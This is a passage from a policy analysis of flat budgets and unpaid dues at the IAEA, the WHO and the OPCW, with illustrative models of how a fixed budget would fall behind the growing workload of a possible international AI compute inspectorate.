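Members disagreed about priorities as well as the total. The Western governments all wanted more regular money for nuclear security, which by then depended on donors for 95% of its funding, and they managed to move part of the cost into the regular budget. Poorer countries would have preferred more money for technical cooperation. Moving an existing activity from voluntary to regular funding makes its funding more secure but does not by itself expand the activity, so part of the 2.7% may not have increased the agency's total resources. The Board set up a working group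 to decide which of the IAEA's duties mattered most.

The negotiation produced one direct response to ElBaradei's warnings: the Board created a fund to improve the laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, which needed about €80 million of work. An American spokeswoman told World Nuclear News that her government was extremely happy with the outcome, although it had been ready to pay for much more.

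The Board provisionally set the 2011 budget at €354.3 million, an increase of 11%, and left a special committee to settle the final figure. Whatever the committee decided, members later returned to something close to zero real growth without having to announce it. Between 2010 and 2026 the regular budget rose from €318 million to €442.1 million, an average of 2.1% a year. That is close to the European Central Bank's inflation target of 2%, and prices rose much faster than that in 2022 and 2023, so the IAEA's purchasing power has probably changed little since 2010.

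### The 2023 revision

The special session of January 2023 added €19.4 million to that year's budget. The increase stayed within zero real growth because it paid for higher prices, not new work. It covered only about half of the price rise that the IAEA had estimated. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, later thanked members for partly relieving the effect of inflation.

The missing half lowered the starting point for later budgets. If members had covered the full estimate, the 2025 budget would have been about €20 million larger with the same later price adjustments. The IAEA may have been trying to recover some of this with the 1.8-percentage-point correction in its 2026–2027 proposal, but members removed the correction when they froze the budget.

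The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, warned in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) that the budget was not keeping up with what members asked of the agency. A month before the General Conference met that year, a shortage of cash was the more urgent problem. By September members owed about €220 million, more than eleven times what they had added in January. Bloomberg reported in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Risks Running Out of Money on US, China Standoff* that the United States owed €77 million and China €60 million.

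Grossi told the Board that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, he said that 44% of members were in arrears and that the only similar case was in 1995. The United States and China were then arguing over matters before the IAEA, including Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines, and Bloomberg noted that governments have traditionally used money to influence the agency. But the United States tends to pay in instalments late in the year, so at least part of its debt may have been routine lateness. Grossi thanked its ambassador for letting the agency use some American money "in a creative way" to get through the month.

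### From zero real growth to a freeze

Members replaced Grossi's zero real growth proposal for 2026–2027 with a freeze that cost the agency €51.0 million over the two years. The General Conference adopted the 2026 appropriations in September 2025, according to a list of resolutions from the IAEA (2025).

Verification has €171.4 million in each of the two years. With the price adjustment, it would have had about €6.5 million more in 2026 and €13.3 million more in 2027.

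In his foreword to the budget, Grossi described rising demand in nearly every part of the agency's work and wrote that members would have to consider how to pay for it "separately". ElBaradei had done something similar in 2007, when he kept to zero real growth and listed the essential investments in another category. Both directors avoided asking for real growth in the budget itself, but in 2025 the members would not accept even a flat budget.

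The IAEA attributes the freeze to an agreement among member states and does not name the governments that wanted it. The Group of 77 and China called the budget the product of "significant compromise" and said it fell below what the agency needed. The EU was also concerned about the freeze. If both blocs accepted it reluctantly, the pressure most likely came from large contributors outside them, such as the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. But the EU's common position may not have reflected every member's view, since France and Germany had both wanted near-zero growth in 2009.

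Comments by Grossi give some support to the idea that the pressure came from more than one country. In August 2026 he said that the members of the Geneva Group privately agreed with much of the American criticism of the UN but did not say so in public, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He was talking about the UN as a whole, not the IAEA's budget, and he was running for UN secretary-general, for which he would need those governments' support. The United States remains the most likely advocate of the freeze because it has long demanded lower costs, but the evidence is circumstantial.

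### Ten years of growing work

According to the IAEA's report for 2025, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by nearly 25% between 2015 and 2025, and the number of facilities and other locations rose by about 10%. A budget with constant purchasing power would therefore have provided 20% less per unit of material and 9% less per location by 2025. If the freeze reduces purchasing power by 7%, those reductions grow to about 26% and 16%.

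The second figure probably better reflects the strain on inspectors, though it counts an enrichment plant and a small research reactor as one facility each.

The workload has grown much more slowly in the past decade than it did in the early years of the ceiling. Material under safeguards rose by a little over 2% a year in the decade to 2025, compared with almost 9% a year between 1989 and 1996. However, the budget rule is now stricter, and growth may speed up again. Grossi expects a rapid increase because many governments have committed to tripling nuclear power capacity in the coming decades.

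### Two objections to the same freeze

The EU and the Group of 77 both objected to the freeze, but they would spend an increase differently. The EU argued in May 2026 that growth in nuclear material and facilities would probably require more money for safeguards. It also thought nuclear security relied too heavily on donors, but it supported further savings and accepted the frozen budget for 2027.

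The Group of 77 wants the regular budget to reflect the equal importance of safeguards, safety and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. It asked for the technical cooperation fund's target, €98 million for 2027, to change in step with the regular budget, including any price adjustment. It also wanted the agency to give technical cooperation the money it had saved on staff costs. Grossi had capped these at 75% of the operational budget and the actual share was 74%, a difference of about €4.4 million a year.

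These positions show why two groups that include most of the IAEA's members did not join to defeat the freeze. If the EU proposed an increase for inspections, the Group of 77 would want a matching increase for development, which would raise the cost for European governments. Under a freeze, neither group gets the increase it wants, but neither has to pay for the other's priorities.

The agency's staff already bear some of the cost. The agency has extended its measures to contain the cost of retired employees' health insurance, and the EU hoped this would not make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

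### Unpaid dues on top of a freeze

In November 2025 Grossi reported that late dues had caused a serious cash shortage. All EU countries had paid in full by then, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). The accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million still outstanding, which was 28% of the regular budget, or more than three months' spending. The European Union called this increase in unpaid dues unprecedented in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026).

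Members owed more in September 2023, at €220 million, but debts are normally higher in September, before the United States has made its late payments. A better comparison is with the end of 2022, when members owed about €97 million, according to the Spanish news agency EFE in *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor*. The debt had grown by 28% in the three years since.

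According to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), some of the largest contributors had not paid by June 2026, when the IAEA had only enough cash to last until mid-August. The size of the late payers' shares matters far more than the number of late payers. If the United States and China paid none of their combined 45% share and every other member paid on time, the year's money would run out in mid-July.

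A frozen budget makes such a shortage harder to manage. The agency had already looked for savings to cope with the freeze, including in staff benefits, so it had fewer easy cuts left when cash ran short. It had also used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, up from 98.2% the year before. With so little unspent, late income soon delays the agency's work.

Late payment also weakens the case for ending the freeze, because governments that pay on time have less reason to vote for a larger budget when others may leave them to pay for it. Restoring the price adjustment in 2026 would have added €16.8 million to what members owed. If the United States and China, the two largest contributors, did not pay their part, the IAEA would have received only about €9.2 million of it, all from governments that were already paying. Tilemann and Carlson argue in The Korea Times that the two countries are exploiting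 the good conduct of Japan, South Korea and Australia, which pay in full and on time.

The arrears were far larger than the immediate cost of the freeze, but that cost keeps accumulating. If the IAEA returned to zero real growth in 2028, prices rose by 2% a year, and members never restored the lost funding, the total loss since 2026 would pass €124.2 million early in 2030. Members can still pay the arrears in the meantime.

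### What has happened since June 2026

It is unclear how much the IAEA has received since June, or exactly how it got past mid-August. It was still operating in September, when Tilemann and Carlson described the financial crisis as ongoing. TASS reported in late August that the United States was preparing to pay $725 million towards its UN debts, but that money was for the UN's own budget and would not have helped the IAEA.

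Grossi said that month that he did not find it "illogical" for a large contributor to withhold or delay money from an institution it disliked, but that it was still obliged to pay its dues. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the reported limits affected two leading agencies in the field. By November, the chemical weapons inspectorate lacked a quarter of its budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

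The IAEA's General Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions in September 2026, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). These resolutions probably concerned the agency's policies and programmes, because the Conference votes on its appropriations separately, so members may still have approved the money for 2027. If they adopted the draft they had discussed in May, the regular budget will stay at €442.1 million for a third year.

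## What did flat budgets do at the WHO and the chemical weapons inspectorate?

Frozen dues left the World Health Organization (WHO) dependent on donors, who earmarked much of what they gave. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on chemical weapons, a decade of zero nominal growth overlapped with the destruction of the world's declared stockpiles. Part of the agency's work was ending, but its head still said it could not maintain its programmes. Both organisations have since lost American money for reasons that have little to do with limits on budget growth.

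### How the WHO came to rely on donors

By January 2022, the WHO's assessed contributions had stagnated for more than a decade. They brought in about $475 million a year, or 16% of its $3 billion annual budget, according to Fletcher (2022), in *WHO Member States Fail to Agree on Raising Assessed Contributions*. If prices rose by 2% a year, contributions frozen for ten years would have lost 18% of their purchasing power.

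Voluntary contributions covered most of the rest. The United States kept its dues frozen while voluntarily giving the WHO much larger sums through several of its health and aid agencies. The Gates Foundation and Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines, were among the five largest contributors in 2018. The IAEA could not have made up for a flat budget this way, because it does not pay its inspectors with donors' money.

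The WHO had more money as a result, but less freedom to use it, because donors often tied their contributions to a particular activity. One of the WHO's oversight committees found that this made it harder to move money quickly in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics also complained that member states had become minority shareholders in an organisation they were supposed to govern.

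### What persuaded members to pay more

Reviews of the WHO's performance in the pandemic recommended higher dues, and Germany advocated for them. A working group of member states considered raising dues, known as assessed contributions, in steps until they covered half of the core budget by 2028–2029. Fletcher reported that about 90 of the 100 countries that replied in writing supported an increase. The group still failed to agree in January 2022, because the United States, Japan, Russia, Brazil and a few others withheld their support.

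Reaching the 50% target would have cost all the members together only about $600 million a year. But the American government would have needed Congress to approve higher dues, and diplomats said some countries feared that other UN agencies would then ask for the same. The State Department had given a similar reason in the 1990s for refusing to exempt the IAEA from zero real growth.

Members nevertheless adopted a resolution providing for the increase later in 2022. It is not clear what changed the holdouts' minds, but the staged approach probably helped, since members still had to approve each rise as part of a new two-year budget and could refuse if unhappy with the WHO's performance. They approved a first rise of 20% for 2024–2025 and a second for 2026–2027, according to *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025).

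The reasons for the second rise are clearer. By the time members voted on it in May 2025, the United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO. Germany, now the most important financial backer, argued that the organization's greatest financial risk was its dependence on very few donors. The WHO had also cut its proposed budget deeply to win votes, and several governments praised its realism. Sceptics still demanded more efficiency and transparency, but nobody objected when the chair put the budget to the meeting.

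The rise in dues has changed the WHO's finances less than the published percentages suggest. Anderson writes that dues will grow from 16% of the core budget at the start of the decade to 40% in 2026–2027. Two rises of 20% take dues only from $475 million to $684 million, which is too little to produce that change. The 16% seems to be a share of the whole $3 billion budget, while the 40% is a share of the core budget, which excludes polio work and emergency appeals. If $600 million more would have brought dues to half of the core budget, that budget was about $2.15 billion a year.

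| Annual figures | About 2021 | 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | $475m | $684m |
| Core budget | $2.15bn | $2.1bn |
| Whole budget | $3.0bn | $3.1bn |
| Dues as a share of the core budget | 22% | 33% |
| Dues as a share of the whole budget | 16% | 22% |

The share of the core budget covered by dues has risen by about half, and the share of the whole budget by about two fifths. Some of the increase in the core share comes from budget cuts. If members had kept to the $5.3 billion that the WHO originally wanted for the two years, the same dues would have covered 26% of it. If the core budget stays at its present size, two more 20% increases in dues would bring their share of it to 47%, close to the target.

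### What the American withdrawal cost the WHO

The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Its headquarters was to lose nearly a quarter of its annual funding, and the regional offices 14%. The African region faced the largest regional cut, at $153 million.

Lost American dues explain only part of the $1.1 billion reduction. If the United States owed 22% of the WHO's assessed contributions, as it does at the UN, its share of the new total would be about $300 million over two years, a little over a quarter of the reduction. Most of the rest must be lost voluntary contributions, from the United States or from other governments that were cutting aid at the same time.

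A larger assessed share would have made the WHO less vulnerable to individual donors, but would not have protected it against a member leaving. If nobody took over the American share, the two 20% rises would leave total dues only 12% above their old level.

Unlike the IAEA's regular budget, the WHO's approved budget includes a great deal of money that nobody has yet agreed to give. After the vote on the reduced budget, the WHO still lacked about $1.5 billion of the $4.2 billion, although China had promised $500 million over five years and dozens of countries had become voluntary donors for the first time. MOPAN (2025), a network of governments that assesses international organisations, reported a $500 million gap in funding for salaries, which forced the WHO to draw on its reserves.

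### The OPCW's flat budget and shrinking stockpiles

The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Its inspectors watched eight states destroy their declared stockpiles. They also inspect factories that handle chemicals a state could use to make weapons, a task that continues after the stockpiles are gone.

For roughly a decade, until 2021, members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, held its budget to zero nominal growth. At 2% inflation, that would have cut its purchasing power by 18%. In 2021 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, told members that the agency had suffered an "unmitigated loss of purchasing power" and could not maintain its programmes on this basis, according to a summary of that year's conference (Quinn 2021, *OPCW*). Members then allowed limited zero real growth for 2022–2023.

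A flat budget does less harm when work is disappearing. Suppose verifying destruction takes up a fraction d of an agency's effort and comes to an end, while new work equal to a fraction v appears. After n years of zero nominal growth with inflation a, the agency's resources per unit of work, compared with the start, are

(1 / (1 + a)ⁿ) / (1 − d + v)

With inflation at 2% for ten years, the agency breaks even if d, the share of its original work that has ended, is 18% and there is no new work. If d is 30%, it has 17% more in real terms for each remaining task. But new work equal to 15% of the original effort would turn that gain into a loss of about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that staff who watched a weapons plant can easily move to other duties.

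The OPCW's work also declined later than the stockpiles did. By late 2021 the United States had destroyed over 97% of its chemical weapons, but OPCW inspectors still kept a continuous presence at both of its remaining plants, because a plant needs a team of inspectors however little it has left to destroy. The last of the 72,304 tonnes that states had declared was destroyed only in July 2023 (Costanzi 2023, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*). Much of the reduction in work probably came after members had begun to relax the budget freeze.

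Industry inspections are a better test of whether the ceiling hurt routine work, because the OPCW has an annual target for them. In 2014 members set the target at 241 inspections. The agency planned 200 for 2025 and 210 for 2026, and did not expect to return to 241 until 2027. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) attributes the reduction to the pandemic, not to money. A larger budget might have allowed a faster recovery, but there is no direct evidence of this.

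The return to 241 industry inspections in 2027 will still test the budget. That is 15% more than in 2026, while the money for verification rises by 2.9%, according to the OPCW's budget decision (2025). Members expected to keep their dues at €80.0 million in both 2026 and 2027 by using money left over from earlier budgets. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) supported zero nominal growth for the two years.

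### Who paid for Syria and for naming attackers

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW soon had work it could not have planned for. It had to check Syria's declaration, which proved incomplete, and investigate repeated chemical attacks. From June 2018 it also had to identify who was responsible for the attacks, and a new Investigation and Identification Team took on that work.

Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, opposed the team however it was funded. In 2018 members voted on the OPCW's budget for the first time, at the request of Russia and Iran. In 2019 Russia and its allies tried to block the next budget because it included money for the team, but they lost by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*. The Russian ambassador also objected to voluntary funding, saying it would let sponsors hire investigators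 to reach the conclusions they wanted, as Evenimentul Zilei's *Atacuri chimice în Siria* reports.

This dispute was more about the team's mandate than its cost, but it shows that a majority could put contested work into the regular budget, which every member had to help pay for. The OPCW can adopt a budget with the support of two thirds of the members present and voting. In 2021, members approved the first budget after the freeze the same way, by 102 votes to 12 with 18 abstentions. Governments at the IAEA have generally preferred a budget that nobody opposes.

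The work in Syria grew again after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors into places they had never seen, and by November 2025 they had visited 19 sites, including 15 suspected locations that Syria had never declared. They planned to visit 17 more around Damascus. The government said it could not afford to find and destroy the weapons itself.

Members nevertheless decided that voluntary contributions should pay for most of the OPCW's work in Syria. They also set up a special Syria fund, which the Republic of Korea welcomed in *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) as the first of its kind in the agency's budget. The fund received €438,498 from a 2023 surplus, equal to about 0.5% of the 2026 budget. The OPCW says such surpluses usually consist mostly of dues that arrived too late to spend in the year they were meant for.

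The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the members' own policy, because in the same decision they asked the OPCW to bring all its core programmes into the regular budget as far as practicable. As Arias pointed out, destroying chemical weapons is about as close to the core of the Convention as any task could be. Members did agree to reconsider the funding during 2026 and specified that the Syria fund set no precedent.

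Voluntary money makes some sense here because the work should eventually end, and a permanent increase in dues would be a poor way to pay for a temporary task. Some costs, such as helping Syria to clear mines and secure roads, also fall outside the OPCW's normal duties. But the agency had by then been working on Syria for 12 years, and donors could still stop paying before the work was finished.

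The OPCW could not simply fund the new programme with money from the completed destruction programme. States that possess chemical weapons reimburse some of the cost of verifying their destruction, so the OPCW lost part of its income when that work ended. For 2026 it expected only €247,835 from these reimbursements.

### The unpaid dues of 2026

The OPCW's financial crisis in 2026 resulted from unpaid dues. Members had approved a budget of €83 million, but by November about €20 million, or a quarter of it, had not been paid. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the largest payer had not paid its 2026 contribution in full, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

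That payer is the United States. Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that the country had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. The remaining €13.6 million would account for about two thirds of the shortfall, so other members must also have owed several million euros.

The United States appears to have withheld its dues deliberately. Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the country had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The US embassy in The Hague did not immediately respond to questions about the unpaid dues. Stricker notes that the State Department had identified the OPCW as directly advancing American security, so the decision does not seem to reflect a low opinion of the agency's usefulness.

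The OPCW's €8 million cash reserve could not cover a gap of this size. Three quarters of the annual budget lasts until the end of September, and the reserve pays for about five more weeks, so without savings the agency would have run out of money in early November. It had also emptied the reserve in October 2025, but late payments at the end of that month kept it running until the new year. In 2026, not enough money arrived in time.

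Dallafior asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while the OPCW revised its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The pause included deployments to Syria that donors had partly funded. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that she warned operations could stop altogether from 1 January.

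Germany gave the chemical weapons inspectorate €1.4 million and Spain gave it €350,000 in November, but both donations were reserved for specific purposes and could not fill the gap in its regular budget, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). Even without those restrictions, they would have covered less than 9% of the gap.

A more generous budget rule would not have prevented the crisis. A 2% increase for inflation in 2026 would have added €1.6 million to the dues members owed the OPCW, with about a fifth of that owed by the United States. The United States, the largest contributor, supported zero nominal growth in November 2025 but still left most of its share of that budget unpaid.

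### How much three agencies can show

The IAEA, the WHO and the OPCW all had flat dues, but they differed in what happened to their work and in how freely they could use donors' money:

| | Work during the ceiling | Use of voluntary money | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities increased | Not for inspectors' salaries | Old equipment and missed inspection goals |
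| WHO | Hard to measure | Paid for most programmes | Dependence on donors |
| OPCW | Destruction work declined, while Syria added new work | Paid for much of the work in Syria | Loss of purchasing power, with little direct evidence of missed inspections |

The differences fit the idea that a ceiling does most harm when an agency's compulsory work is growing and donors cannot pay for it. The OPCW's experience is weaker support for this than it first appears, because the main evidence that the freeze damaged its programmes is Arias's complaint, and the head of any agency has reason to ask for more money. The pandemic also disrupted the OPCW's inspections just as the freeze was ending.

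The WHO is a poor test of the effect of workload, because there is no natural limit to how much an organisation could do for the world's health. It is more useful as evidence about money, because its members kept assessed contributions flat for over a decade and the organisation still did not stay small. This suggests that capping these contributions can change who controls an agency's spending more than it changes the total.

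Three agencies are too few to separate these influences statistically. They are also not a random sample, because funding crises attract reporters and auditors, while an agency that coped well with a flat budget would receive little attention. A better test would compare the same agency before and after its ceiling was lifted, but other events confound the comparison in both available cases. The OPCW finished verifying the destruction of stockpiles soon after its freeze ended, and the WHO lost its largest contributor soon after its dues began to rise.

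The American decisions were sudden, so their effects are easier to identify. Even so, some organisations were much more exposed than others. UNESCO also expected to lose the United States as a member, but MOPAN reports that UNESCO forecast a shortfall of only 8%, partly because it had found more donors.

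## How quickly would a flat budget fall behind growing AI compute?

If inspection work doubled every year, a flat budget would cover only half of it after about 14 months, even if inspectors became 10% more productive each year. If the work grew by 25% a year, with the same productivity gains, coverage would take nearly five and a half years to fall to half. Nobody can yet say which rate is more realistic, because no AI inspectorate exists and researchers have described its possible tasks in much more detail than its costs.

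### What an AI inspectorate would do

Academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, began calling for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Researchers have since worked out what its inspectors might check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals. Seven included a register of AI chip locations, and seven included inspectors at data centres. Three also included rerunning some of the workloads that operators declare, such as training a model, to check that the results match.

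Inspectors could start a register by recording new chips at a few factories, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has traced about 78% of the most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Trade records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls consistent with smuggling.

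National regulators could do much of this work. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with their governments and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An international body that mainly checked the regulators' records would need fewer staff than one that compiled the records itself.

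At the data centres, inspectors could begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody moved them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as immediately possible if governments let them in. Setting up joint monitoring of everything that passes through the gates would take up to two years.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous checks on chip use at declared sites. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some declared workloads. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker,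 Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could probably get round monitoring devices on or near the chips until researchers made substantial progress on the technology. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

An inspectorate could do all this without people at every site. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a body modelled on the OPCW and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. It would rely mainly on remote monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked wrong or a member asked.

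Cost estimates are scarce. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) projects that inspectors could verify data centres within a few years, but some types of agreement would first require major investment in purpose-built equipment. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a monitoring cost in a mathematical model, but he chose the figure to illustrate his argument rather than estimating it from real inspections.

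Nuclear inspections are a very rough guide to staffing. The IAEA expected to hire eight or nine inspectors for Japan's Rokkasho plant. At that rate, the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks would need about 800 to 900. If each inspector cost an assumed €200,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the total would be €160 million to €180 million, close to the €171.4 million that the IAEA has for all its nuclear verification in 2026. However, a data centre may need far fewer inspectors than a plant that handles plutonium.

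### What would make the work grow?

The growth of the workload depends on whether inspectors mainly check sites, chips, power use or workloads. The available growth rates mostly describe computing power and electricity:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the world's AI chips | 2025 | 3 times | 8 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
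| Largest data centre, by computing power | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, by performance | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, by electrical power | 2019–2025 | 2 times | 12 months |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Recent years | 1.7 times | 16 months |

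The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and describe the leading systems, not the world's total stock. The estimates of total computing power and capital spending come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rate for new chips from its *AI chips*, and the rates for the largest data centres from its *AI data centers*.

The number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power, because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips Broadcom shipped for Google rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. A register of individual chips would grow at the slower rate.

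The number of sites is probably growing more slowly still, but no reliable estimate of the rate exists. Epoch AI's database has expanded from 13 large American sites in late 2025 to 99 sites, partly because its researchers extended their search. The largest data centre has been growing about as fast as the world's total computing power, which suggests that companies are putting much of the new equipment into bigger sites. Inspectors who already monitor a site's gates may have little more to do when it adds another hall, just as adding spent fuel to a monitored storage pool creates little extra inspection work.

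In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If the sites outside the database were on average a tenth as large as those in it, there would be about 1,100 of them. The total would be similar to the 1,035 nuclear installations that the IAEA forecast for 1997. The true number could be much lower if the database is missing some large sites, or much higher if inspectors had to visit every small one.

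Checks on workloads could grow as fast as compute itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors can examine a sample of chips for evidence of forbidden runs. Let C be the number of chips in the world and n the smallest number that could complete a forbidden run in the time allowed. If n is a small fraction of C, the sample s needed for a probability q of including at least one of those chips is approximately

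s = (C / n) × ln(1 / (1 − q))

A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 30 days would need about 39,000 H100s working at full speed. In a world with 20 million H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 1,200 chips for a 90% chance of including one used in the run. This simplified calculation assumes the chips are registered and each keeps a usable record.

A sample of 1,200 chips is small, but it would have to triple if the number of chips tripled. Faster chips have the same effect, because a forbidden run needs fewer of them. The sample therefore grows with total computing power as long as the limit on training runs stays the same. If governments raised the limit as fast as compute grew, the sample would not grow.

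They may have to lower the limit instead. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. If the limit halved every year while the world's compute tripled, the sample would grow sixfold each year. A lower limit would also make hidden sites harder to find. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become impractical before checks on registered chips do, and at that point a larger budget might not help much.

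Rerunning workloads would also become more expensive as compute grew, because inspectors need their own computing time. If they reran one part in 10,000 of the work done by the world's AI chips, they would need roughly one ten-thousandth as much hardware. With AI investment approaching $1 trillion a year, they would have to buy about $100 million of new equipment annually. Checking only large training runs would cost much less.

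### Three illustrations

Suppose an inspectorate can cover all its work in the first year. Its budget then stays constant in real terms, the work grows by a fraction w each year, and each unit of money does a fraction p more work each year. After t years, the share of the work it can still cover is

((1 + p) / (1 + w))ᵗ

and this share falls by half after

ln 2 / ln((1 + w) / (1 + p))

years. The nuclear case below uses the growth in material under safeguards over the decade to 2025. The other two use assumed rates and are not forecasts.

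| Illustration | Growth in work | Productivity gain | Covered after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | 2.3% | None | 98% | 89% | 80% | 31 years |
| AI work that depends mainly on sites | 25% | 10% | 88% | 53% | 28% | 5.4 years |
| AI work that depends mainly on compute | 100% | 10% | 55% | 5% | 0.3% | 14 months |

The assumed doubling of work each year is slower than the recent growth in the world's AI compute because some of the work would depend on sites or factories instead. The assumed productivity gain of 10% a year is generous, since most of the IAEA's savings recurred but did not grow. If work doubled every year, a single saving of 20% would offset less than four months of growth.

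The choice between zero real growth and a nominal freeze would make little difference in the fastest case. If prices rise by 2% a year, a freeze shortens the time to halve from 31 years to 16 in the nuclear example, but only from 14 months to 13 and a half when work doubles every year. The IAEA's members spend months arguing over the price adjustment, but the outcome of a similar argument at an AI inspectorate would have little effect on its ability to do its job.

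A generous starting budget would only delay the shortfall. An inspectorate that began with four times the money it needed would fall behind after 2.3 years if its work doubled annually, or after nearly 11 years if the work grew by 25% a year. Members may also be reluctant to approve so large a surplus.

Gan's model suggests that the need for monitoring could grow even during a complete pause in AI development. In his example, two countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding computing power. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years, it takes only 5.7 months, because it has more compute. The other country then has less time to respond, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster.

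By Gan's figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating more than doubles in two years, a rise of about 45% a year. A flat budget that covered only the monitoring needed at the start would soon be too small, while one 74% larger would be enough until nearly month 19. Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimates, so the real need might grow more slowly.

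Compute may not continue to grow at its present rate. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production, which could also limit the inspectors' workload. Growth could also slow without an agreement. Epoch AI expects the leading companies will eventually be unable to expand their compute as quickly unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Quarterly additions of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

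### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Automation could make AI inspections much cheaper per unit checked. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could begin visiting data centres now, but visits require a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Once engineers have designed a reliable device for monitoring chips, a manufacturer can make a million of them. Nuclear inspectors also use automatic equipment, but manufacturers cannot build an inspection system into every component of an enrichment plant.

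Cheap checks can become a large expense if their number grows fast enough. Suppose visits and other site work account for 90% of an inspectorate's costs and grow by 25% a year, while automated checks account for the other 10% and double each year. Total costs would be 2.6 times as large after three years and nearly six times after five, by which time the automated checks would cost more than the site work. The cost of the automated checks would stay flat only if the cost per chip halved every year.

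AI equipment also changes much faster than nuclear material. If the world's AI compute triples each year, 89% of it is less than two years old. An inspectorate with a two-year budget would finish each budget period responsible mostly for equipment that did not exist at the start. Even a recent inspection can become outdated. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's database gave 1,246 megawatts later that month. Some of the difference may be a revised estimate, but if all of it was new construction, the site grew by almost a third in a few weeks.

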